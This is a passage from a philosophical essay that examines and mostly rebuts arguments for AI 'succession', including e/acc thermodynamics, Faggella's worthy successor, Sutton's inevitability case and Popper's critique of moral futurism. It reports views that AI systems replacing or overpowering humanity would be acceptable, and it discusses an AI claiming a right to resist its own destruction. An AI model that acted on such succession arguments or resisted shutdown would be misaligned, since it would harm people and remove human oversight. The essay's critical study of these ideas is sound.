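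The choice of thresholds also affects how readers see the losses. In a story of growing complexity, farming and industry are steps forward. Someone who was enslaved on a sugar plantation, or whose people lost their hunting grounds to farmers, was part of the same increase in energy use. A good historian will mention such people, as Christian does, but to say they were wronged she needs a moral judgment that she can't derive from the energy figures.

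Big History can still help with practical decisions by showing how much modern societies depend on a steady supply of energy and how earlier societies collapsed when theirs failed. Two readers who accept this may disagree about whether to build a hydroelectric dam, because one cares most about the families who will get electricity and the other about the valley it will flood.

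## Accelerationist claims that the universe favors intelligence and energy dissipation

Chaisson measured the flow of energy through stars, animals and machines but denied that the universe has a purpose. The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, were less cautious. In July 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and the pseudonymous bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. *Notes* begins with the thermodynamics of simple matter and ends by urging people to speed up technology, whether or not the future belongs to human beings. According to Vox, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers as his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's computer company.

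### From physics to the "will of the universe"

Verdon and bayeslord wrote their text as a string of short points. Its main argument has seven steps, which are claims of quite different kinds:

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy can settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well. | Physics, under certain conditions |
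| 2. So the universe strongly favors futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. | Stretches the physics |
| 3. Life, evolution, intelligence and finally consciousness are products of this tendency. | Stretches the physics |
| 4. Companies and states compete as organisms do, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that helps civilization grow. | Analogy |
| 5. Competition adapts to change better than central control does. | Economics |
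| 6. We should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this growth. | Evaluative |
| 7. We should have no special allegiance to biological life. | Evaluative |

Step 6 depends on the bridge premise that people should help along whatever the universe favors. Verdon and bayeslord do not argue for this premise. Instead, they write of "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and Verdon has called e/acc a "meta-religion".

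### What the physics covers

The physics that e/acc relies on comes from "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", a paper by Jeremy England, an American physicist who studies matter under a steady supply of energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, works through the paper.

England started from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backward:

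P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For everyday events, ΔS is enormous. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, about a third of a joule of kinetic energy turns into heat, which at room temperature makes ΔS roughly 80 billion billion. The reverse, in which heat from the cloth sets the ball rolling again, is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

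This result compares a process with its own reverse, but e/acc needs a comparison between different futures. England derived an equation for that too. Suppose some matter starts in one state and could end up in either of two others. Which is more likely depends on four things:

- how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium (closer is more likely);
- how easily each could turn back into the starting state, which mostly reflects how complicated the route is (easier is more likely);
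- how much energy the matter dissipates on the way, on average (more is more likely);
- how much that amount varies from one possible route to another (less variation is more likely).

Verdon and bayeslord mention only dissipation, but England's equation favors the outcome that dissipates more only if everything else is equal. Similarly, a cheaper restaurant attracts more customers if everything else is equal, but nobody could predict from prices alone which of two restaurants will be full tonight.

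The other factors matter a great deal for life. If a tree and its soil were inside a barrier that only light and heat could cross, the tree would turn sunlight into sugar, burn the sugar, and give off heat. If the tree died, the sunlight would still become heat by warming the bare soil. A forest may absorb somewhat more light than sand because it is darker, but black rock also absorbs more light than sand. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also points to Mercury, which is much smaller than the Earth but receives about as much sunlight in total because it is so close to the Sun. Mercury dissipates that energy without any life.

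Whether life appears on a planet therefore depends mostly on its chemistry. England's equation includes the chemistry, but only as quantities that nobody can calculate for a whole planet. To find out whether silicon-based life could develop at 200 °C, for example, a scientist would still have to study the reactions of silicon.

Step 2 also applies England's theory to the universe as a whole, which the theory doesn't cover. It describes systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive usable energy from outside. A dish of bacteria that is kept warm and shaken meets these conditions, and so does the Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy, and ordinary thermodynamics predicts that such a universe will use up its free energy. Even if the universe did favor entropy, there would be little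 reason to think it favors minds, because black holes contain vastly more entropy than all living things.

England's equation describes driven systems and has four competing terms. It is a mistake to turn it into a forecast for the cosmos, though the essay finds no error in the derivation itself.

### From entropy to usefulness

Verdon and bayeslord also change what the universe is supposed to favor. Near the start of their *Notes*, it favors matter that captures free energy and will "convert it to more entropy". Later, when they discuss the "will of the universe", it favors civilizations that are better at "converting it to utility". Producing entropy is very different from producing utility. When an oil company burns off unwanted gas at a well, nearly all the gas's free energy becomes heat at once and benefits nobody. If the company piped the gas to a hospital, the energy would also end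 up as heat, but it would keep patients warm first. Thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer the hospital. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares judging a civilization by its entropy to judging a chef's cooking by the excrement it becomes.

A civilization with more energy can often do more of what people want. A defender could argue from this, but the argument, like Chaisson's remarks on social progress, makes energy valuable only as a means.

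The argument for markets relies on another scientific result, the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of the British statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher. According to the theorem, roughly, selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, for an average of two. In the next generation, three quarters of the bacteria are the faster kind, so the average rises to 2.5. If all of them had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at two. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that societies should encourage variety and experiment, and that regulation slows progress by suppressing them.

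But "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means the number of descendants, and the bacteria in the dish might be an infection that is becoming harder to treat. To apply the theorem to companies, we have to replace descendants with something like profit, and a company can make a profit by inventing a vaccine or by dumping waste in a river. Selection also reduces the variety it depends on. After enough generations, nearly all the bacteria are of the kind that reproduces faster, and their average fitness stops rising. Similarly, one company may drive out all its competitors, so a law against monopolies might preserve more variety than leaving the market alone.

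Verdon and bayeslord have better arguments against central control, which don't depend on what the universe favors. They argue that officials use simplified models of an economy nobody fully understands, that information gets distorted on its way up to them, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. Economists have made similar points for generations, and anyone can test them by comparing how well people live under different systems. The evidence might favor light regulation of software and strict regulation of nuclear plants. Appealing to cosmic trends wouldn't settle how much to regulate, because if the universe produced markets, it also produced regulators.

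In a comment below the text, one reader told a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. Verdon could reply that the woman contributes more to civilization than her tumor does. But that makes her contribution the reason to treat her, and if she is retired and too frail to work, Verdon may have no reason left. Most people think the doctor should treat her because she is ill and wants to live.

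### Consciousness and the forks of evolution

In support of step 7, on biological life, Verdon and bayeslord argue that intelligence must eventually move to machines if it is to reach the stars, where most free energy is. Some critics fear that those machines might be "zombies", intelligent but without conscious experience. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses this fear, arguing that zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious beings.

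Verdon and bayeslord give no evidence for this prediction. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years, presumably without much of an inner life. If consciousness takes energy and an unconscious machine could do the same work with less, competition would favor the unconscious machine. By reassuring readers about zombies, Verdon and bayeslord also treat consciousness as worth having whichever way the competition goes. If whatever the universe favors were good, a universe that came to favor zombies would show that zombies are better, and no one would need reassurance.

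Some accelerationists also argue that human intelligence would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had feared new species branching off from it. That is probably right, and we may be glad that our ancestors did not stop it. But a man whose grandparents met as wartime refugees owes his existence to the war, and he need not think the war was good or that the world should have another. Our existence may be good for us, but that does not show that an earlier species had a duty to make way for us.

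### Verdon on "is" and "ought"

Verdon made a separate argument in a Twitter thread, which other users have reposted. He mocked critics of AI for repeating that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", and claimed that non-equilibrium thermodynamics lets us do exactly that. His derivation equates "what ought to be" with "what is probable". This is the predictive "ought" in "thunder ought to follow", and it gives nobody an obligation. Verdon knew this, because he went on to say that he was "purposefully misconstruing the two definitions". He then offered another argument, that in the long run the two come to the same thing:

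1. What people think ought to be depends on their values.
2. People get their values largely from their culture.
3. Cultures compete, and the values that survive are those that help their holders grow.
4. This competition is itself a product of thermodynamics, which favors growth.
5. So the values that survive will approve of the growth that thermodynamics makes probable.

The third line is partly true. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, required celibacy, and almost none are left. But values can also spread without leading their holders to have more children. The Catholic Church has required most of its priests to be celibate for about nine centuries, and it replaces them by recruiting men from other families. A chain letter spreads because it gets people to copy it, whether or not they benefit.

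Line 4 is weaker still. Missionaries win converts by persuasion, not because their religion dissipates more energy than its rivals, and England's equation has no term for persuasion. The winning values also may not be the ones accelerationists like. The Amish, who avoid much modern technology, have large families and double their numbers about every twenty years. If values last because the groups that hold them grow, Amish suspicion of technology has a better record so far than e/acc.

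If Verdon is right about selection, and almost everyone a thousand years from now will value growth above all else, we could predict what those people will praise and teach their children. Someone who wants her values to last would also have a practical reason to combine them with habits that help a community grow. The Shakers, for example, forbade marriage, and their community might have grown more if they had allowed it.

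But the prediction would not show that the future majority is right. The Shakers also believed that women should lead the church equally with men, and that belief did not become false as their numbers fell. If slave-owning states had conquered all the others, most people today might have inherited the belief that slavery is acceptable, but slavery would be just as bad for the slaves. Verdon can correctly say that slavery would then be right *according to the values that survived*, but those values do not settle whether someone today should free her slaves.

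The argument also gives him reason to doubt his own values. If people admire growth because that attitude spreads, the attitude's popularity is poor evidence that growth deserves admiration. Similarly, a person who learned that she liked a song only because an advertiser had played it to her repeatedly might listen to it more critically.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organized the 2025 gathering of successionists in New York, makes a different case from Verdon's. The notes to *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, describe a series of interviews about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The difference lies in the word "deserve", since an AI could come to control the future without deserving to.

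In a New York speech reported by Vox, he contrasted "cosmic questions" with an ethics that would tie our moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes". He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience bliss we cannot imagine. He also borrows the term "potentia" from the philosopher Spinoza for the powers by which living things act and persist, and he hopes these powers will keep expanding far beyond what humans can do.

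His argument can be set out like this:

1. Consciousness and potentia are valuable wherever they occur.
2. An AI could one day have far more of both than humanity ever will.
3. So it would be better for such an AI to shape the future than for humanity to do so.

The first line does not mention a trend. If physicists proved that the universe tends toward unconscious machines, Verdon would have to welcome those machines or judge them by a standard that he did not get from physics. Faggella could still say that consciousness is precious, which would give him a reason to resist the trend. Moore's charge of a naturalistic fallacy does not apply to Faggella either, so long as he doesn't claim that "good" *means* "conscious". Moore's chief goods, love and the appreciation of beauty, also involve consciousness. Google co-founder Larry Page also did not need to appeal to a trend when, in 2015, he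 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. He meant that Musk favored his own species without good reason, much as a racist favors his own race.

Trends play a smaller role in Faggella's thinking. He dismisses the hope that people will stay in charge forever as a fantasy of an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". This is the constraint reading of the bridge premise, on which a trend only limits what we can achieve. On this reading, if something will replace us whatever we do, we should try to make it good. He does not go as far as Sutton, who has said that we should embrace succession because it is inevitable.

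### Consciousness, potentia and replacement

The remaining objections to Faggella's case concern its claims about value. More potentia does not always mean more consciousness. A machine might spread through the galaxy and repair itself for a billion years without ever feeling anything, while a small community of conscious beings lives happily on one planet and then dies out. The machine has more potentia but no consciousness. If Faggella prefers the community, potentia matters mainly for the experiences it makes possible. If he prefers the machine, he needs a reason other than the preciousness of consciousness.

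Critics of successionism object more generally to choosing an impressive scientific term as the source of all value. By one standard definition, complexity is greatest in random noise. Entropy is greatest when matter has dispersed into a thin, uniform gas. Nobody wants either outcome, so neither quantity can be all that matters. "Potentia" is too vague for anyone to calculate its maximum, but that doesn't show the maximum would be attractive.

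Some sympathizers read Faggella more generously. They take him to be asking what *kind of process* should shape the future, and they include respect for individual people in the answer. This makes the proposal more appealing, but respecting individuals also means not replacing them against their will.

The same critics compare a successionist to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. A person who loves the forest would be right to refuse, even if she can't list everything she would miss. Forests can still be improved. Many in the eastern United States lost their giant chestnuts to an imported fungus, and most walkers would be delighted to have the chestnuts back and the ticks gone. But they would judge that forest better by what they already love about forests. Similarly, Faggella's successor would need to have much of what people value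 in their own lives, not merely a higher score on some quantity.

Even if an AI passed that test, Faggella's conclusion about replacement would need the further premise that one being's value can make up for the loss of another's. Parents who think that every child's life is precious have a reason to welcome a second child, but not to give up the first because the second promises to be happier. Similarly, if conscious machines are valuable, that is a reason to treat them well and perhaps to create some, but the universe has room for both them and us. One AI researcher at the New York gathering seemed to accept something like that premise. He told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But a novelist would still have reason to object to being killed after a publisher received her manuscript.

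### Value to someone

That reporter, Sigal Samuel, answers in the article that no one can assess value from a cosmic point of view, because value is "always value to someone", and human beings are valuable to themselves.

Her remark is a strong objection to appeals to the "will of the universe". If value is always value to someone, the direction of the universe could be good for people, animals or conscious machines, but not for the universe itself, which has no welfare to improve. On this view, an increase in entropy that benefits nobody is not an improvement.

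This objection is less effective against Faggella because it can mean two things. It may mean that nothing is good unless some conscious being gains from it. Faggella can agree, since a conscious AI would be such a being and its bliss would be good for it. Or it may mean that a future can be good for us or good for them, but never better than another overall. This contradicts Faggella, but it also prevents Samuel from saying that an AI killing everybody would make the world worse, and not just worse for us. She would have to argue from what people owe one another, or from what they have reason to want for themselves.

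Samuel does not want to keep the species exactly as it is. She accepts that humans will probably look very different in a million years, and notes that farming has already reshaped our jaws. She rejects the idea, which she finds in Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, that technology should heal but never enhance. She complains that humanists have not yet said which changes are worth wanting, and that successionists have filled the gap. The complaint is reasonable, and "value to us" is a sensible place to start answering it, because people can ask what a brain implant would do to their friendships or their privacy without first asking what the universe favors.

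### The right to put ourselves first

Other critics of successionism draw on Hume to argue that physics limits which successors are possible, but that nobody can work out from the laws of nature alone which ones to want. They suspect that people with a gift for mathematics are especially likely to forget this, because mathematics is much tidier than human life and gives its users power over the world. Being moved by a beautiful proof is some evidence that contemplating it is worthwhile, but no evidence that we should fill a galaxy with proofs nobody will ever contemplate.

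On this view, human beings may defend themselves without first showing that they are the best use of their atoms. A woman may refuse to leave her house even if a larger and happier family would enjoy it more. She may also care most about her own children without claiming that they are better than other children or that her neighbors should love them just as much. Humanity may similarly favor its own survival.

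Successionists have replied that if humans may put themselves first, so may AIs, and an AI could use this principle to justify taking everything within its reach. The people who build AI could also use it to justify pursuing their own goals. Succession might even happen without theft or violence, if people gradually sold or handed over everything they controlled. If critics instead appeal to what makes a future good overall, they may find that a future without humans would have more of it. Some successionists add that "us" is an arbitrary boundary, because they feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to intelligent machines.

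The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that having a goal is enough to justify pursuing it. But the woman who won't leave her house makes a weaker claim: she and her neighbor may each keep their own home, but neither may seize the other's. An AI with the same rights could resist being destroyed without having a right to destroy us. This ban on seizure does not rule out a gradual handover to which everyone agrees, and people who dislike the idea will have to persuade others not to agree.

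The AIs that might replace humanity also do not exist yet, so nobody wrongs them by declining to build them. A family with an empty room may refuse a lodger strong enough to throw them out, even if he would have the right to defend himself once he lived there. The developers of a powerful AI cannot justify the risk by saying that everyone may pursue their own goals, because they would be taking that risk on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it.

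## The argument that the coming order is right because it is coming

An AI developer who has not obtained everyone's agreement may answer that this makes no difference, because somebody will build powerful AI anyway. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate work, claim that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or to leave others to start it. The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit quotes them in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Such claims have a long history. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) mentions the Apostles, who awaited the second coming of Christ, and the Marxists, who awaited the collapse of capitalism.

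Popper called the belief that history follows a course we can foretell "historicism", and he attacked it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In chapter 22 he turned to a moral view that often accompanies historicism, that the right side is the one that will prevail. He called this view "moral futurism".

### "Coming might is right"

Popper's main example was Karl Marx. Popper thought Marx had strong moral convictions but refused to rely on them. Marx hated capitalism because it gave the rich power over other people and made workers sell themselves on the market, which resembled slavery. But he would not defend socialism by calling it just, since he thought people's ideas of justice depend on their class. Instead, he tried to show that socialism was bound to come.

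This leaves it unclear why anyone should take the workers' side. Popper supplied an answer that he thought Marx's theory implied:

1. The capitalists and their morality will disappear, and the workers and theirs will win.
2. Nobody can prevent this, any more than anyone can suspend the law of gravity.
3. So it would be mad to resist.
4. So we should side with the workers and adopt their morality.

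Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels came close to making this argument in *Anti-Dühring* (1878). He held that no morality is final, but that proletarian morality is the most likely to last because it represents the future.

Popper argued that line 4 would not follow even if the forecast were certain. A factory owner who knew that the workers would win could still fight them, emigrate, or give his factory away. Whether to accept a morality because it will be the morality of the future is itself a moral question, and knowing the future does not answer it. In Popper's account, for example, Plato and Marx both claimed to know where society was heading, but Marx welcomed it, while Plato regarded it as decay and tried to stop all change.

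Popper regarded moral futurism as a form of "might is right". He read the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel as holding that the existing state sets the moral standard, so nobody can criticize it. Moral futurism holds instead that "coming might is right", so nobody can criticize the coming order. Popper pointed out that if a futurist calls a conservative a coward for siding with today's rulers, the conservative can reply that the futurist is siding with tomorrow's.

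A further problem is deciding which date counts, because "the future" could mean tomorrow or five hundred years from now. In the summer of 1940, many people in France expected Germany to dominate Europe, and some of them recommended collaboration for that reason. They chose correctly if the right side is the one that would hold power two years later, but not if it is the one that would hold power after five. A moral futurist could avoid this problem by waiting for the final outcome, but Popper objected that none of us will live to see it.

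Popper's account of Hegel is less reliable than the argument he based on it. Kaufmann (1959) complained that Popper had relied on an anthology for students and on a mistranslation. Hegel did write that what is actual is rational, but he did not count everything that exists as "actual", and he thought anyone could see that many existing things are not as they should be. Popper's objection still applies to people who do hold the view he attributed to Hegel, such as the French collaborators.

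### What Marxists wanted socialism for

Marxists reply that Popper mistook their reason for wanting a classless society. They want it because of what it would do for people. Kamenka (1962), in *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, thought a belief in a free and fully cooperative society motivated Marx's work. Cornforth (1968), a British Communist replying to Popper in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, judged a society's openness by what it lets its members do. *The Critics Criticised*, another Marxist reply, predicts that cruelty and hatred will disappear once class divisions no longer matter, and adds that Marx thought morality needed a theory of objective conditions to succeed. On this account, the theory of history shows whether people can reach the goal, which is good for other reasons.

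This is a good reply, and Popper accepted part of it. He wrote that Marx's faith was "fundamentally a faith in the open society" and attributed Marx's influence to his "moral radicalism". We can tell which reason people had by what they do when the forecast fails. According to Easson (1976), in *An Examination of Sir Karl Popper's Political Philosophy*, Popper thought that Marx's theory of the coming revolution was testable and that events had refuted it. Anyone who supported socialism only because it was coming should then have given it up, but those who wanted it because it would end exploitation could go on wanting it, and many did.

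A Marxist who replies in this way needs evidence that a classless society would make people kinder. Lives can depend on whether such claims are true, as Popper learned as a teenager. In June 1919, when he was sixteen and a communist, the Vienna police shot several young people at a demonstration that the Communists had encouraged. He recalled in his autobiography that Marxist theory justified such losses on the ground that capitalism claimed more victims than the revolution would. Popper realized that he had accepted this reasoning without examining it, though it requires the revolution to be very likely and very beneficial.

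Critics also objected to the way Popper presented his opponents. Grim and Dim's *Popper Falsifies Marx* (1984) quotes his admission that he had constructed arguments for historicism that no historicist had ever made, to his knowledge. He wanted to give the position its best defense, but his readers may conclude that Marx held every part of that position. Not all Marxists think the future is settled. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse insisted in *Historical Laws* (1959) that there had always been alternatives to barbarism.

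### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the forecasts themselves. He argued that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so scientific predictions are conditional. For example, a thread will break if someone hangs enough weight on it. Popper thought historical prophets left out the conditions because they could not imagine them changing.

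He also gave a general argument against predicting history:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history scientifically.

The argument works against detailed forecasts, but not against all forecasts. In 1961 an engineer could reasonably expect people to reach the moon within a couple of decades, although nobody yet knew how to land there. She could predict that others would find a solution without knowing what it would be.

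### Berlin and Carr on responsibility

In "Historical Inevitability" (1954), the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that if class, nation or economic forces left people no alternative, it would make no sense to praise or blame them. A historian who thinks that Genghis Khan could not have avoided his massacres has no grounds for calling him wicked. Berlin did not claim to have refuted determinism, but he argued that people who profess it rarely notice how much of their ordinary thinking they would have to give up. He also suspected that the doctrine attracts people because it relieves them of responsibility.

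If Berlin is right, inevitability undermines praise as much as blame. If Lenin had no alternative to leading the Bolsheviks to power, he deserves no credit for it. But we could still judge the outcome, just as we can say an earthquake was bad for a city without blaming the earthquake. So even a thorough determinist can ask whether the coming order will be good.

E. H. Carr, an English historian of Soviet Russia, answered Berlin and Popper in *What Is History?* (1961). By determinism he meant only that every event has causes and could not have turned out differently unless some cause had been different. His example was an acquaintance called Smith, who is usually friendly but one day answers a greeting rudely. We look for a cause, such as a quarrel with his wife, and we still hold him responsible for his rudeness. Carr thought historians treat the people they study the same way. He also noticed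 that people object selectively to talk of inevitability. Hardly anyone minds when a historian explains the Norman Conquest without dwelling on the alternatives, but people who suffered from the Russian Revolution want to hear how it might have been avoided.

Carr was right that explaining an event does not excuse the people who caused it. But his kind of determinism does not support moral futurism. In his sense, everything that happens was inevitable, including revolutions that failed and massacres that succeeded, so calling an outcome inevitable is no reason to favor one side. Showing that resistance is useless would require the much stronger claim that a thing will happen *whatever* people do. Carr did not make that claim, and he pointed out that historians do not in practice treat events as inevitable before they occur. In a later chapter, however, he wrote with some sympathy of historians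 who had both recognized the direction of history and endorsed it. A historian may do both, but she needs a reason for the endorsement.

### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by reward. In the abstract of a talk, he moves directly from calling AI the "inevitable next big step" to concluding that we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

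He gave a fuller argument to Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organization directs humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. Patel accepted all four steps.

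This is a better argument than an appeal to the direction of the cosmos, because each step is a claim about people and machines that others can examine. Popper's point about knowledge barely weakens line 2, which predicts only that researchers will understand intelligence, not what they will find. But his point does make it hard to know what the successors will be like. Line 3 requires more than the ability to build superintelligence. Scientists have cloned sheep, dogs and monkeys, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned human baby, partly because many countries forbid it. People stand to gain much more money and power from superintelligence than from cloning, so the example does not refute Sutton. Line 4 is plausible if we compare humans with chimpanzees, but less so if we compare humans with each other, since brilliant mathematicians rarely run countries.

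Line 1 describes a political condition that people could change, and Sutton does not want them to change it much. In the same abstract, he warns against centralized control of AI based on fear and recommends decentralized cooperation. He may be right, since a world authority strong enough to stop AI research might be dangerous in other ways. But his forecast then depends partly on people taking his advice, so he should not call the outcome inevitable.

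Sutton also asked Patel's listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". He described four great stages: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things now give rise to designed entities. Animals and plants are replicators, and parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. He expects designers, however, to understand the minds they build and so be able to change them deliberately.

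Sidgwick had used the same phrase to make a moral point, that from the point of view of the universe one individual's good matters no more than another's. Someone who adopted Sidgwick's version would ask how the fourth stage will affect everyone who lives through it. Sutton's sequence shows that designed minds would be new, but something can be both new and bad, as a new disease would be.

### Patel's replies

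Sutton granted that some successions would turn out badly. He told Patel that we should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. He also thought it was up to us whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them.

Patel answered that kinship would not settle the matter. The Nazis were human, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs. He thought the present state of the world "pretty bad", which made him open to change. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s would still have been wise to ask what kind of change he was supporting.

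Patel's examples work because they draw attention to what the successors would be like, and so do Sutton's own answers. If some successions would be bad, inevitability alone is not a good reason to embrace succession, contrary to what the abstract recommends. Patel proposed giving AI systems values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, much as parents teach their children values without trying to plan their careers. When Sutton asked whether any values were universal, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

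Sutton's wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his forecast. If succession is inevitable, it may be voluntary in the limited sense that people can choose how to respond to it, as a tenant whose building is about to be demolished can choose her next apartment but cannot choose to stay. For succession to be voluntary in the usual sense, people would have to be able to refuse it, and then it might not happen.

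### Preparing, resisting and approving

If succession really is certain, someone might conclude that we should prepare for it, that we should not waste effort resisting it, or that we should approve of it. Death is a useful comparison because nearly everyone agrees that it is inevitable.

The fact that something is inevitable can be a reason to prepare for it, if preparing will do some good and is worth the trouble. Because death is certain, parents of young children have reason to write a will. Marx made a similar point about society in the preface to *Capital*, writing that a society cannot skip the natural phases of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Patel's proposal about the values of AI systems is also a kind of preparation.

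The case against resisting usually relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant. Nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. Applied to succession, it gives a valid argument:

1. If we ought to prevent succession, we are able to prevent it.
2. We are not able to prevent it.
3. So it is not true that we ought to prevent it.

This conclusion removes a duty, but it does not make resistance a mistake. To show that resistance would be a waste, we would also have to show that it achieves nothing else and that the effort would do more good elsewhere. Those premises are sometimes false. Doctors cannot abolish death, but they can postpone it for decades, and their patients are usually glad of the extra time. The Jewish fighters who rose against the Germans in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 did not expect to win, but few people think they should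 not have fought.

Line 2 is also hard to establish. No single trawler owner can save a stock of cod by staying in port, but all the owners together could, and governments have closed fisheries for that reason. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil offer a choice between hastening the AI revolution and waiting for others to begin it, they describe the position of one company, not of humanity. Sutton's argument likewise gives reasons to think that people *will not* agree to stop, which is different from being unable to. Unwillingness does not remove any obligation they have to stop, just as a man who has the money to repay his debts still ought to repay them even if he never will.

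The inevitability of an outcome may affect what we can do about it, what is worth attempting and how we should prepare, but it doesn't make the outcome good. That conclusion needs the further premise that whatever is inevitable is good, and hardly anyone believes that about death. Astronomers expect the brightening Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day, and nobody concludes that this will be good. It would be even stranger to conclude that we should help bring about something that will happen whatever we do.

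Sutton might say that he is only recommending a healthy attitude, since he told Patel that he encourages people to "think positively" about succession. Such advice can be sound, as a woman who has lost a leg may be happier once she accepts the loss. But accepting the loss does not make it good, and she still has good reason to sue if the surgeon removed the wrong leg.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

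A prediction can also affect what it predicts. If enough depositors expect a sound bank to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so enabled him to fulfill it. He thought Marx relied on something similar. In a passage that the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* reprints, he wrote that Marx saw announcing socialism as the way theory could help bring it about, by making people conscious of the coming change and their parts in it.

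Kulveit explains why such announcements might appeal to people who build AI. Many of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will outdo them and dread the possibility of extinction. They have learned to associate technology with progress, and they want to be on the winning side. Kulveit argues that ideas spread when they relieve such tensions, whether or not they are true. Successionism does this well, because AI developers who accept it can believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good.

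If this is right, believing that succession is inevitable could make it more likely. Engineers who think someone will build superintelligence anyway have less reason to turn down a job building it, and legislators who think the same have less reason to regulate it.

Kulveit's account explains why successionism might spread, but it does not show that successionism is false, a question he says he is leaving aside. Other beliefs about AI may also spread because they are comforting or flattering. People who warn of disaster, for example, can enjoy feeling that they see what others miss. Kulveit goes too far when he suggests that we should distrust claims about the "arc of history" because every genocidal ideology has made them. The American minister and abolitionist Theodore Parker made a similar claim in 1853, when he described the moral universe as an arc that bends toward justice. He was right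 about slavery, and he would still have been right if it had lasted much longer.

Believing a prophecy does not always bring it about. In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, because a young prophet had promised that their ancestors would then return and drive out the British. Historians estimate that about 40,000 people starved. The title of Kulveit's later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, refers to this disaster. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a flood warning persuades a town to build a levee.

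The more a forecast depends on people believing it to come true, the less inevitable the outcome is, since people might stop believing it. When belief helps bring about the outcome, the forecaster is also partly responsible for it. The director of an AI company who tells legislators that nobody can stop superintelligence may be right, but if they drop a bill because of her claim, she has helped make it true.

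## Whether a trend can tell anyone what to do

Some trends, such as rising entropy, continue whatever people believe or legislate. The action-guidance objection is that a trend's existence is no basis for advice, whether or not people can resist the trend. If they cannot, there is no point in telling them to go along with it. If they can, they need a reason to go along, and the trend's existence does not supply one.

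### Mill's dilemma

The objection adapts an argument from Mill's *Nature*, published in 1874, the year after his death. Mill noticed that people who recommend following nature use the word in two ways. "Nature" can mean everything that happens, including everything people do. In that sense everyone follows nature all the time, "equally whether he acts well or ill". Someone crossing a narrow bridge obeys the law of gravitation whether he falls off or keeps his balance. He needs to know which laws to make use of, and that depends on whether he wants to get across.

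"Nature" can also mean what happens without deliberate human action. Advice to follow nature in this sense has content, since it rules out even plowing a field or putting on a coat. Mill thought it absurd because people act to change what would otherwise happen.

Mill blamed part of the confusion on the word "law". The law of gravitation describes what bodies do, whereas criminal law sets rules for what people may do. Montesquieu treated the two as comparable when he remarked that the material world keeps its laws much more strictly than people keep theirs. But nobody can break a law of physics, so there is no point in urging people to follow one.

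The second half of Mill's argument needs a change before it applies to trends. The growth of cities consists of human actions, so people who go along with it are not leaving things alone. For trends, the dilemma runs like this:

1. Either a trend holds whatever people do, or people can resist it.
2. If it holds whatever people do, every action is equally in line with it, so it recommends none of them.
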